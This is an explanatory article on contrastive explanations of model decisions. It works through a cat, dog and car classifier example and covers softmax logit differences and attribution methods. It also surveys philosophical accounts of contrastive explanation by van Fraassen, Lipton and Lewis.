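# Should explanations of model decisions be contrastive between competing outputs?

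## What it means to explain a choice between outputs

A contrastive explanation of a model's decision gives the reason the model produced one output rather than another. The alternative may be a different label that an image classifier could have given a picture, or a different next word from a language model. Many methods for explaining single decisions identify only which parts of the input or the network raised the score of the output the model gave. Researchers disagree about whether this explains the decision, since the model also had to select that output over the others, and the same parts may have raised the others' scores just as much.

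The dispute mainly concerns methods that developed alongside large neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) traces these methods to the question of why a model made a particular decision. It distinguishes them from mechanistic interpretability, a later line of work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. Researchers in that field face the same difficulty, because they also have to decide what counts as a part of the network contributing to an output.

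### Scores, probabilities and competition

A classifier turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses it to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design in which the last layer has one row of weights per class. The model computes a class's logit by multiplying each entry in the vector by the matching weight in that class's row and adding the results.

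Language models work the same way, but with far more possible outputs. Most of them are transformers, networks that refine a representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) over many layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that the last layer's representation yields a logit for every token in the model's vocabulary, which often contains tens of thousands. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

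A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Writing z for a logit and p for a probability:

p(cat) = exp(z(cat)) / [sum of exp(z) over all outputs]

Outputs compete because every output's logit appears in the softmax denominator, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other output. A logit has no meaning on its own, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The gap between two logits is meaningful because it alone determines the ratio of their probabilities: p(cat)/p(dog) = exp(z(cat) − z(dog)).

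Researchers call the output the model gave the "fact" and the output they compare it with the "foil", terms borrowed from the philosophy of explanation. The logit difference is the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil. In the design that Jacovi and colleagues describe, it depends only on the difference between two rows of weights, so any part of the vector that supports both classes equally cancels out. Probabilities are a less consistent measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a part of a model that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

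### Attribution and the parts of a model

An attribution divides an output's score into signed shares, one for each input or internal part of the model. Shares that raise the score are evidence for that output, and shares that lower it are evidence against it. A single-output explanation attributes one output's score without reference to any other output.

One popular family of methods measures how sensitive the score is to each word but reports only the size of that sensitivity, without its sign. Readers can see that a word mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. Partly for this reason, Yin and Neubig (2022) left these methods out of their experiment with people in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*.

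Attributions can also cover the parts inside a network. In a transformer, an attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to a recognisable property of the input or of the coming output. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the word "dog" might activate features for "animal" and "pet". A circuit is a set of connected parts said to carry out a given behaviour, such as continuing a phrase that occurred earlier in the text. A behaviour can have more than one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. Some parts work by suppression, lowering an output's score or keeping another part inactive.

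Researchers test what a part of a model does by intervening on it. Ablation removes the part or replaces its activity with an average. Activation patching copies the part's activity from one run of the model into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores the activity of one part. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", substitutes the stored activity, and looks at how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" move.

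### A cat on a leash

An invented example shows what a list of supporting evidence can leave out. Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat", "dog" and "car", and it receives a picture of a leashed, furry animal with cat-like ears. Suppose also that the fur, the ears and the leash each add a fixed amount to each output's logit.

| | cat | dog | car | cat minus dog | cat minus car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
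| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ears | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Leash | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit, or logit difference | 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability | 0.618 | 0.375 | 0.007 | – | – |

A model labels a picture "cat". Fur added the most to the "cat" logit, 3, and ears added the second most, 2. Fur also added 3 to the "dog" logit, so it contributed nothing to the choice of "cat" over "dog". Without the fur, the logits fall to 1.5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", but the gap is still 0.5 and "cat" is still about 1.65 times as probable as "dog". Fur is, however, the most important evidence in the picture for choosing "cat" over "car". Whether fur explains the answer therefore depends on which label "cat" is compared with.

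In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) gives the example of a crow, whose beak, feathers and wings are a poor explanation for the label "crow" because a magpie has them too.

Something close to the fur case occurs in a real image classifier. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) split a network's internal activity on pictures of beagles into ten recurring visual patterns. They then attributed the logit difference between "beagle" and "English foxhound", a breed the model often confuses with the beagle, to these patterns. Several important patterns raised both logits strongly, so much of their effect on the difference cancelled, whereas in the invented fur case the cancellation is complete. Visser and colleagues read this as shared dog-like evidence. One pattern that was important for "beagle" in general mattered much less for this pair, and another clearly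 favoured "foxhound". When they changed the foil to the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model seldom confuses with the beagle, more patterns favoured "beagle" alone. They caution against relying on the exact scores, because the ten patterns reconstruct the network's activity only approximately.

The leash raises a different problem. It lowered the logit for "cat", so a list of supporting features omits it, and a reader of that list can't learn that the picture contained evidence against the answer. Without the leash, the logits would be 5, 3 and 0, and the probability of "cat" would be about 0.88 instead of 0.62. A user who wants to know why the model was so unsure about a plain picture of a cat would need to know about the leash.

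### Three demands on an explanation

When people complain that an explanation lists only the evidence for an output, they may want it to include the evidence against that output, compare the output with a specific alternative, or identify a change to the input that would have altered the result. A method can do one of these without doing the others.

An explanation can report evidence against an output without comparing it to another output. A signed attribution of the "cat" logit gives fur +3, ears +2 and leash −0.5, so fur still ranks first and the leash looks minor. But the leash also raised the "dog" logit by 1, which an attribution of the "cat" logit cannot show. Its effect on the choice of "cat" over "dog" is therefore −1.5, three times as large. Undoing only the −0.5 would bring the probability of "cat" to about 0.73, while undoing both effects would bring it to 0.88.

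The gap narrows if the method attributes a probability or its logarithm instead of a logit, because softmax makes both depend on the rivals' logits. Removing the fur lowers the natural logarithm of the probability of "cat" by only 0.12, while removing the ears lowers it by 1.24, so fur no longer ranks first. But each score combines the effects of all the rivals. The 0.12 comes entirely from "car", which gains on "cat" when the fur is removed, and a reader who sees only the score might well think that fur helped the model tell cats from dogs.

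Naming a foil makes clear which alternative output the explanation addresses. Yin and Neubig give the example of GPT-2, an early language model, completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A single-output explanation usually points to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and so supports "crying" and "walking" as much as "barking". Their contrastive explanation identifies "dog" as the reason for "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" as the reason for "barking" rather than "walking".

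Choosing the foil is not obvious when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) sets out a procedure for cases where the model has made a mistake. The researcher takes the highest-ranked token in the model's top ten that would plausibly have led to a more correct continuation. If there is none, the researcher tries the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and if that also fails, supplies a token by hand. This procedure relies on there being a better answer to aim at, so it helps less when the model's answer is correct and several foils may be equally natural.

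Naming a foil does not guarantee that an explanation shows opposing evidence. Yin and Neubig also built an unsigned contrastive version of the sensitivity score. For the choice of cat over dog, such a score would rank ears first and leash second without showing that ears favoured cat and leash favoured dog. A display that showed only what favoured cat over dog would list the ears and omit the leash, so the opposing evidence would still be missing.

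The remaining demand, for a change of input that would alter the result, calls for a counterfactual explanation. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines this as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them change, with no smaller subset that would do the same. In the example, only the ears qualify. Without them, the logits are 2.5 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", so the model answers "dog". Removing the fur does not change the decision, even though it has the largest weight in the "cat" column. That a feature can have a large weight without affecting the decision is one of the paper's two objections to explanations by weight.

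They also object that people can't work out from weights what to do. If a bank's system refuses someone credit, the applicant may learn that income and loan size weighed most heavily, but still not know whether changing either would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fall short.

A counterfactual explanation can also omit relevant evidence. "Without the ears the answer would have been dog" is true and useful, but it leaves out the leash, which had already brought "dog" most of the way to overtaking "cat". Some contrasts also have no matching counterfactual. The last column of the table shows why the model answered "cat" rather than "car", yet no combination of removals puts "car" ahead.

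In this invented example, anyone with the full table could meet all three demands with a little arithmetic, because the contributions are given and add up. In a real network, the effect of one input often depends on the others, and a method has to estimate each contribution by comparing the input with a chosen baseline that represents its absence. An explanation that meets one demand therefore can't always be used to meet the others.

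### The question and the main positions

Can an explanation of a decision report only what supported the chosen output, or must it also cover the evidence against that output and the evidence about competing outputs? There are three broad answers.

One view is that explanation requires a contrast. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, draw on social science for the claim that people understand every explanation against some foil, stated or not. They extend this to LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that score input features by measuring how the output changes when features are altered or removed. On their view, these methods also have foils, built out of many altered inputs, but users would not guess what those foils are. For example, a reader given "fur" as an explanation forms a false belief about the model if they assume the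 foil is dogs, but not if they assume it is cars.

Jacovi and Goldberg also show that knowing the highlighted words support a decision explains little by itself. They propose a system that first makes a decision from the whole text, then highlights words that lead it to the same decision on their own. For a long, mixed review of a book holder that the system classified as positive, the single word "nice" could pass that test, but it would tell the user almost nothing about how the complaints affected the decision. They add a foil to the design for this reason.

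The argument better supports the claim that explanations can be misunderstood than the rule that every method must name a rival output, because readers who supply their own rival will sometimes choose the right one. A contrast also omits information. Someone checking whether the classifier responds to animals at all needs to know about the fur, which the comparison with "dog" leaves out.

A second answer is that signed evidence about the chosen output is enough. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, though it does not argue against foils. The method holds a language model's response fixed, blanks out chosen words of the prompt, and measures how much the log-probability of the response changes. It then divides that change among the words so that the positive and negative shares add up exactly to the total. It needs no foil, which is an advantage when the response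 is a long chain of reasoning with no single obvious alternative.

Liang and colleagues tested the method's faithfulness, meaning how closely its explanations match what the model computed, by deleting the words it ranked highest. On one of their deletion measures, it scored better than six other methods in 10 of 13 sets of tasks. This is good evidence that the scores track how much the words support the response being explained. But the test examines only that response, so it cannot show whether a user would also have needed a comparison with a rival response.

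The third answer is that it depends on the question. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for language models have no fixed meaning until someone states which score they divide, what stays constant, which output is at issue, how the model generates it, and which inputs may receive a share. For example, when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the French words before "noir" deserve much of the credit for helping the model predict it, but if the question is which English word accounts for "noir", the answer should be "black".

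Nguyen tested how much it matters whether an attribution explains a token's logit, log-probability or probability, using the same token for all three across 120 questions. The resulting rankings of the prompt's words agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 means the same order. Nguyen used one attribution method and mostly one model, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

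On this view, comparing with a foil is one of several legitimate choices of score, and a single-output explanation is at fault only when someone reads it as answering a different question. That seems right for the cat on the leash, where every column of the table is correct. But Nguyen leaves the choice of question to the application, and a user who asks only "why cat?" has not said whether they mean rather than a dog or rather than a car.

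## Philosophical arguments that explanation needs a contrast

Philosophers of science were debating whether explanations need a contrast long before anyone applied the question to neural networks. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, sorts them into two camps. Contrastivists hold that every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", even when the alternative is unstated. Non-contrastivists hold that people can explain a fact on its own, and that explaining a contrast amounts to explaining plain facts with something added. On the contrastivist view, a list of what supported a model's output "cat" explains nothing until someone specifies an alternative output, while on the non-contrastivist view the list may already be an explanation.

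### Why-questions with unstated alternatives

The best-known example comes from Alan Garfinkel's book *Forms of Explanation* (1981), and Gijsbers retells it. A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading an honest life. The priest's wording fits both questions, which differ only in their contrast.

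Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built a theory on this kind of ambiguity. On his account an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the proposition the asker wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the asker wants.

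The question "Why is this conductor warped?" has different answers depending on whether the alternative is that a different conductor warped or that this one kept its shape. The asker may also want to know what events led up to the warping, what standing conditions made it possible (a magnetic field, say), or what function it serves. Someone who asks why blood circulates may likewise want to know that the heart pumps it or that the body needs oxygen.

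A direct answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". It is true if P and A are true and every other member of X is false. It counts as an answer only if A bears the relation R to P and X. So it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if they both have it.

Van Fraassen then adds some tests of how good an answer is, though he admits to having less confidence in them. One is how far the answer, A, favours the topic over its rivals, and he shows that A can do this while making the topic less probable. For example, there might be a thousand possible outcomes. Ten of them, including the one that occurs, start with a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. A then lowers the actual outcome's probability to 0.090 but leaves every rival below 0.001. The actual outcome is less probable than before, but it was tied with nine others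 and is now far more probable than any of them. A list of only the factors that raised the probability of the fact would leave A out. Lowering the topic's probability does not in itself make an answer better, however. "It was sprayed with defoliant" is a poor answer to why a plant is alive, because it favours the plant's being dead.

The weak point of the theory is the relevance relation, R. Kitcher and Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that if nothing restricts R, anything can explain anything. If an asker's R connects the warped conductor only with the weather in Paris, then "because it rained in Paris" is a direct answer, as long as it did rain. Van Fraassen can say that it is a bad answer, since rain in Paris does not favour warping over keeping shape. But his tests rate an A most highly if, together with accepted theory, it implies the topic and rules out its rivals, and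 "it rained in Paris and the conductor warped" does so trivially. To exclude such answers, he would have to say which relations are really explanatory. Kitcher and Salmon argue that he would then have to accept an objective virtue in theories beyond their fit with the phenomena, which he does not want to do. Cani (2016) defends him in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, arguing that Kitcher and Salmon misread the role he gives to context.

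The objection shows that naming an alternative is not enough to explain an outcome, because whatever the explainer cites must also have some real connection with that outcome, but it does not count against the contrast class itself.

### The Difference Condition

Peter Lipton used causation as that connection. His Difference Condition (1990), quoted in Miller (2018), requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This difference consists of "a cause of P" and "the absence of a corresponding event in the ...".

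Lipton's standard case concerns paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a few of them. Michael Scriven gave an earlier version of the case, which Kitcher describes as the paradigm of explaining a very unlikely event. In the version Lipton discusses in *Making a Difference*, Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis is a cause of his paresis. If Jones never had syphilis, his medical history lacks the corresponding event, so both halves of the condition hold and the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. It explains this even though syphilis is not sufficient for paresis, and a doctor who knew only that Smith had syphilis would have expected him not to develop it.

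Suppose that Jones also had untreated syphilis. Nothing about Smith has changed, and his syphilis still caused his paresis, but it no longer explains why he rather than Jones has paresis.

Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", the logic of a controlled experiment. Mill looks for a cause by seeing what differs between a case where the effect occurs and a similar case where it does not. Lipton's explainer already knows the causes and picks out the one that differs.

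He thinks this gives people "sufficiency on the cheap". On the older deductive-nomological model, associated with Carl Hempel, an ideal explanation derives the event from laws of nature and prior conditions, showing that it had to happen. Hardly anyone can do that for a real event. A contrastive explanation doesn't require the full derivation, because it holds fixed everything the two cases share.

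Lipton also argues that a complete deductive explanation can be less useful than a contrastive one. Suppose his car is emitting black smoke and God gives him a complete deductive explanation. Many of the causes it lists also keep the car running, so removing one might only stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

### Two ways to do without a special kind of explanation

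Dennis Temple (1988) held that "why P rather than Q?" means only "why P and not Q?", and that one answers it by explaining P and not-Q separately. Lipton criticises a similar view, which he calls the exclusion model, in which one explains P and then points out that P left no room for Q.

That model fails for Smith and Jones, since Smith's illness did not protect Jones. It also fails when the outcomes do exclude each other. Suppose Johnson won a race held at high altitude. The altitude may explain why he beat Christie, who runs badly in thin air, but not why he beat Williams, who runs as well at altitude as Johnson does. If it were enough to explain Johnson's win and then rule out the others, the same explanation would work for both opponents.

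Temple's own version handles the disease example better, because it allows a separate explanation of why Jones stayed well, but it is no improvement on the race example. Shan points out in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that when P and Q cannot both be true, "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P, so the foil adds nothing to the question.

David Lewis takes a more accommodating view in *Causal Explanation*, where he argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, whatever made the driver reckless, and the building of the road. Nobody could recount it all, so every answer to a why-question is partial, and people have ways of indicating which part they want. One way is to give a contrast, which they use to ask for information about the actual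 history that would not also have been true of the alternative's history.

His own example is why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The right answer is that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would be the wrong answer because it would equally have been a cause of going to any of the other places. Similarly, fur doesn't explain why a model chooses "cat" rather than "dog", because it supports both.

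Lipton objects that this test lets in too much. Suppose that Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The invitation from Monash still passes the test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, yet it no longer seems to explain why he chose Melbourne. The accounts give different verdicts on whether the cause explains the contrast:

| Contrast | Cause | Exclusion model | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
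| Smith rather than Jones has paresis | Smith's syphilis; Jones had none | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith rather than Jones has paresis | Smith's syphilis; Jones had it too | No | Yes | No |
| Melbourne rather than Oxford | Monash's invitation; Oxford sent none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Melbourne rather than Oxford | Monash's invitation; Oxford sent one too | Yes | Yes | No |

Lipton's verdict in the last row is open to challenge. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, he would not have gone to Melbourne without Monash's invitation, so it made some difference. But a person who hears only about that invitation will probably assume that Oxford sent none, and will be wrong about what decided the matter. Whether Monash's invitation settled the choice depends on whether Oxford also invited him, and even a complete list of the reasons for going to Melbourne would not include that fact.

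This is the strongest philosophical reason for saying something about rivals, and it applies even under Lewis's looser test. His explainer must also know what would have caused a trip to Oxford before deciding which of the actual causes to mention.

### Whether contrasts reduce to plain facts

Lipton's main argument against reduction, which Gijsbers tests at length, is that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact itself. One evening Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it does not explain why he went out at all. If explaining "P rather than Q" always included explaining P, his preference could not explain the contrast without also explaining why he saw *Jumpers*.

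John Carroll, who defends a reduction like Temple's, replies that the preference does explain why Lipton saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept, since a preference only ranks options. A voter can prefer one candidate to another and still loathe both. That preference explains why the voter chose the first over the second, but not why the voter rejected everyone else on the ballot.

Lipton's argument defeats Temple's reduction but not Christopher Hitchcock's. Hitchcock proposed that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while taking for granted that one of the two happened. Given that Lipton saw either *Jumpers* or *Candide*, his taste in plays is enough to explain which one he saw.

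It is unclear how much this helps the non-contrastivist. Shan doubts that an explanation with such a presupposition is still non-contrastive. The doubt seems fair, because the presupposition includes the foil, so an explainer who follows Hitchcock has to know the alternative, just as one who follows Lipton does.

Conversely, a good explanation of the fact may fail to explain the contrast. Lipton considers a derivation of why the mercury in a thermometer rose. It would explain why the mercury rose rather than fell, but probably not why it rose rather than broke the glass, because the derivation assumes that the glass held.

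### Foils that did not happen and cases that did

The Smith and Jones example compares two real histories, while the Lewis example compares a trip he made with a visit to Oxford that never took place. Lipton thought that these contrasts are closely related. He suggested that people who ask about Smith and Jones really want to compare Smith as he is with Smith as he would have been without the disease. Nobody can observe that second Smith, so Jones serves as a surrogate. Gijsbers disagrees and treats the two kinds of contrast as very different.

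Miller defines each kind separately, using structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations that determine the value of each variable from the values of others. One can set a variable to a new value and use the equations to calculate what would have happened.

An explanation of "why P rather than Q?", where Q is a foil that did not happen, consists of two different sets of values for the same variables. The first set is part of a cause of P, and the second would have been part of a cause of Q in a hypothetical variant of the situation. In "why P in this case but Q in that one?", both outcomes occurred, and Miller, like Lipton, calls Q a surrogate. The explanation again consists of two sets of values, but both come from actual cases.

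He applies this to a program that classifies insects and their relatives by features such as legs, wings and stingers. Bees and flies both have six legs, so the number of legs cannot appear in an explanation of why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly". The explanation can say that a bee has a stinger and a fly doesn't, or that a bee has four wings and a fly has two.

The definitions help with a difficulty that Lipton left open. He never said what makes an event in one history "correspond" to an event in another, though he noted that not every absence counts. For example, the fact that Cambridge did not invite Lewis does not help explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. For Miller, the corresponding event is the same variable with a different value. This works well when somebody has already described the situation with a few meaningful variables, as in the insect example,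 but it does not cover how to choose those variables.

One half of each of Miller's pairs gives what would have produced the rival output, but the pair need not contain evidence against the actual output. The leash in the invented picture, for example, lowered the score of "cat", so it did not cause that answer and would not belong in the half of the pair that explains it.

### Two outputs from one run of a model

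A deterministic model that chooses between "cat" and "dog" is an awkward case for the Difference Condition. Lipton concedes that his account "only works smoothly" when there are two actual instances to compare. He gives two examples with only one instance: the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and a particle swerved rather than going straight because it passed through a field.

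The model is like the thermometer. It receives one picture, runs once and answers "cat". Everything that happened in that run is part of both the history of its answering "cat" and the history of its not answering "dog". Read literally, the condition requires an event that is present in one history and has no counterpart in the other, but the two histories are the same.

One way round this is to treat the calculation of each score as a separate history. The model computes a logit for both "dog" and "cat", so there are two actual histories to compare. What a feature adds to one logit is the counterpart of what it adds to the other. In the invented picture, the ears explain the choice because their contribution has no counterpart, while fur does not explain it because its contribution has an equal one. The logit difference gives the same result.

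The fit is imperfect, because Lipton's corresponding event is either present or absent, whereas contributions to a score come in amounts. If the fur had added 3 to "cat" and 2.5 to "dog", the condition would not settle whether the contribution to "cat" had a counterpart. It also does not settle how to treat the leash, which favoured "dog". Lipton lists among his unanswered questions what an explanation requires when several differences "work against each other", so it is unclear whether a contrastive explanation in his sense would have to mention the leash.

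Another way is to ask what would have been different if the model had answered "dog". Since the model is deterministic, a different answer would have required a different picture or different weights. Lipton calls this a backward counterfactual, because it reasons from a changed outcome to changed causes, and he admits such claims are vague. For example, many different pictures would have produced "dog". He thinks a foil reduces the vagueness by narrowing "not cat" to "dog". A comparison with an actual case reduces it further by holding fixed whatever the two cases share. Methods for generating counterfactual explanations develop this idea by searching for a specific change to the input that would change the decision.

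The remaining option is to use a surrogate, a second picture that the model did label "dog". That provides the two instances the condition needs, but the explanation then depends on which picture the researcher picks. For example, a photograph of a hairless dog would make fur look decisive, although fur favoured neither label in the original picture.

These readings can yield different causes, so the instruction to "explain the contrast" does not specify a single method, even when everyone agrees on the foil.

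Language models often choose the next word by a random draw from their probabilities. Lewis holds that nothing can explain why a chance process yielded one outcome rather than another, whatever their probabilities, because the histories of the two outcomes would have been identical. On his view, one can explain why the model gave "barking" and "crying" different probabilities, but not why the draw produced "barking" rather than "crying". One can still explain the outcome that occurred without a contrast, by describing its causal history. Sober's limit is less severe. He holds that a probabilistic hypothesis can explain why E rather than A only if it makes E more probable than A.

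### A failed explanation or an answer to another question

A contrastivist can show that a list of supporting evidence explains nothing only if a plain "why P?" has no answer. Gijsbers examines a counterexample from Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick, in which someone may want to know why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it did not burn red. The contrastivist can reply that this person wants to know why it burned green rather than not green. David-Hillel Ruben dismissed that wording as "just a tedious pleonasm" for the plain question. Gijsbers agrees that the reply looks ad hoc, since a contrast with every other possibility does not narrow the question.

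Gijsbers adds that a complete answer to a plain question, taken literally, would have to include everything that made a difference to the event, which nobody can supply. Suppose he sees his colleague Peter fall past his third-floor window. Someone tells him that Peter was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, and cites the law of gravity. Those facts are sufficient for the event, but he is as puzzled as before, because he wanted to know why Peter was falling rather than safely inside. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are fragments of a full explanation that nobody ever has, and that the rest of the dispute is about how to use the word "explanation". Shan replies that the distinction may then not be worth keeping, since contrastive questions have no complete answers either.

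Even if Gijsbers is right about the word, the Monash case still stands. A list of what supported "cat" gives true information about how the model reached its answer, and on Lewis's account that is enough to explain something. But Lewis also observes that correct information can be the wrong sort for the person who asked. In the invented example, the list shows how "cat" came to have a high score, which explains why the model chose "cat" over "car" but not why it chose "cat" over "dog".

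So the arguments support the milder charge that support-only reports answer a different question, but they do not show that such reports fail to explain at all. Whether that question is the wrong one depends on what people want to know. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and reported as a major finding that people ask why P happened instead of Q, not simply why P happened. He also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and are content with one or two. In his paper on structural models, he says people ask contrastive questions because they tend to ask why when something has surprised them, and the foil, Q, is what they had expected. If that is right, the foil is often only in the asker's mind, and a system that has to explain its answer must either infer it or prompt the asker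 for it. Only experiments with people who receive explanations can test these claims about people.

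## What the mathematics of attribution scores implies

Philosophers disagree about whether a list of the features that support "cat" answers the question people mean to ask. Softmax creates a more basic problem, because two models can give the same probabilities for every picture and still yield different lists. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that amount is a constant, such as 1, the attributions don't change either, but they do if it depends on the picture.

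### Shifting every logit at once

Let g(x) be any function of the input x, and add it to every logit:

z′(cat) = z(cat) + g(x), and likewise for "dog", "car" and any other output

Adding the same g to every logit leaves every probability unchanged for every input, because exp(z + g) equals exp(g) times exp(z), and the factor exp(g) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But a method that divides the new "cat" logit among the input features must also divide g, which can be anything.

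Suppose someone alters the invented classifier so that a leash adds an extra 10 to every logit. The leash's contributions change from −0.5, 1 and 0 to 9.5, 11 and 10. The logits become 14.5 for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 10 for "car", and the probabilities are still 0.618, 0.375 and 0.007. An attribution of the "cat" logit now ranks the leash as by far the strongest evidence for "cat", although it was weak evidence against "cat" in the original model.

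Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, studied gradients, which measure how fast a score changes as each input changes slightly. They proved that adding the same function g of the input to every logit adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient but leaves the training loss and its gradient unchanged. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

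The proof shows that for any classifier there is another that behaves the same but has different logit gradients. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading gradients, and Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that logit gradients usually look sensible. They suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. When they trained image classifiers to make that implicit model fit the data better, the gradients became better at identifying pixels that the classifier could do without. If they are right, a logit gradient may carry more information about what cats look like than about how the model separates cats from dogs.

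Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a standard image classifier, by adding to every logit 10 times the activity at the upper-left position of one of its last layers. The model's output probabilities did not change. Heat maps based on a logit moved to the upper-left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, while those based on a probability did not move. Further training would not remove the added term, because it does not affect the loss.

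This was deliberate tampering, shown on a few pictures, but training does nothing to prevent such shifts, so they could also arise by accident. Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs could produce models that behave alike near a given input but rank the same two features in opposite orders.

The logit difference is immune, because g cancels:

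[z(cat) + g(x)] − [z(dog) + g(x)] = z(cat) − z(dog)

In the altered classifier, the leash still contributes 9.5 − 11 = −1.5 to the choice of "cat" over "dog". This invariance is the strongest mathematical argument for a contrast, but a contrast removes only one source of arbitrariness. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. So models that behave almost identically can have very different gradients, even when the gradients are taken of probabilities.

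### What the gradient of a probability compares

Attributing a probability also cancels the shift, and Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, worked out what such an attribution compares. Two facts about softmax are enough to derive their result. A small rise in the "cat" logit raises p(cat) at the rate p(cat) × (1 − p(cat)). A small rise in the logit of a rival s lowers p(cat) at the rate p(cat) × p(s). Writing ∇ for a gradient, the chain rule combines these into:

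∇p(cat) = p(cat) × (1 − p(cat)) × ∇z(cat) − p(cat) × [sum over rivals s of p(s) × ∇z(s)]

Taking out the common factor p(cat) × (1 − p(cat)) gives:

∇p(cat) = p(cat) × (1 − p(cat)) × {∇z(cat) − [sum over rivals s of a(s) × ∇z(s)]}

where a(s) = p(s) / (1 − p(cat)) = exp(z(s)) / [sum of exp(z) over the rivals]

The weights a(s) are a softmax over the rivals alone, so they sum to one and the closest rival gets the largest weight. Wang and Wang call the expression in curly brackets the weighted contrast.

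In the invented picture, the rivals' logits are 4 for "dog" and 0 for "car", which gives weights of about 0.98 and 0.02. If each feature is either on or off, the gradients of the logits are the contributions in the original table. The weighted score for fur is then 3 − 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 0, or about 0.05.

| | "cat" logit alone | cat minus dog | cat minus the plain average of its rivals | weighted contrast |
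|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Ears | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leash | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.48 |

The plain average gives fur a score of 1.5 because "car" counts as much as "dog", even though the model gave "car" a very low probability. The problem gets worse with many classes. On a classifier of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that subtracting the plain average left the heat maps almost unchanged, because each rival had a weight of only 1/199. Subtracting only the strongest rival is the same as naming it as the foil. The maps for the top two classes are then exact negatives of each other, and they cannot show evidence about the third class. In one picture, the bird's head supported the third-ranked class more than the top class, and only the weighted version showed this. The weighted version also did better in their tests with altered images.

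The weighted contrast is also the gradient of the log odds of "cat", the logarithm of p(cat) / (1 − p(cat)). It therefore explains why the model favours "cat" over all other outputs combined. Ruben thought "rather than not green" added nothing to a plain why-question. For a softmax model, he is right about questions concerning the probability of "cat", but not about those concerning its logit.

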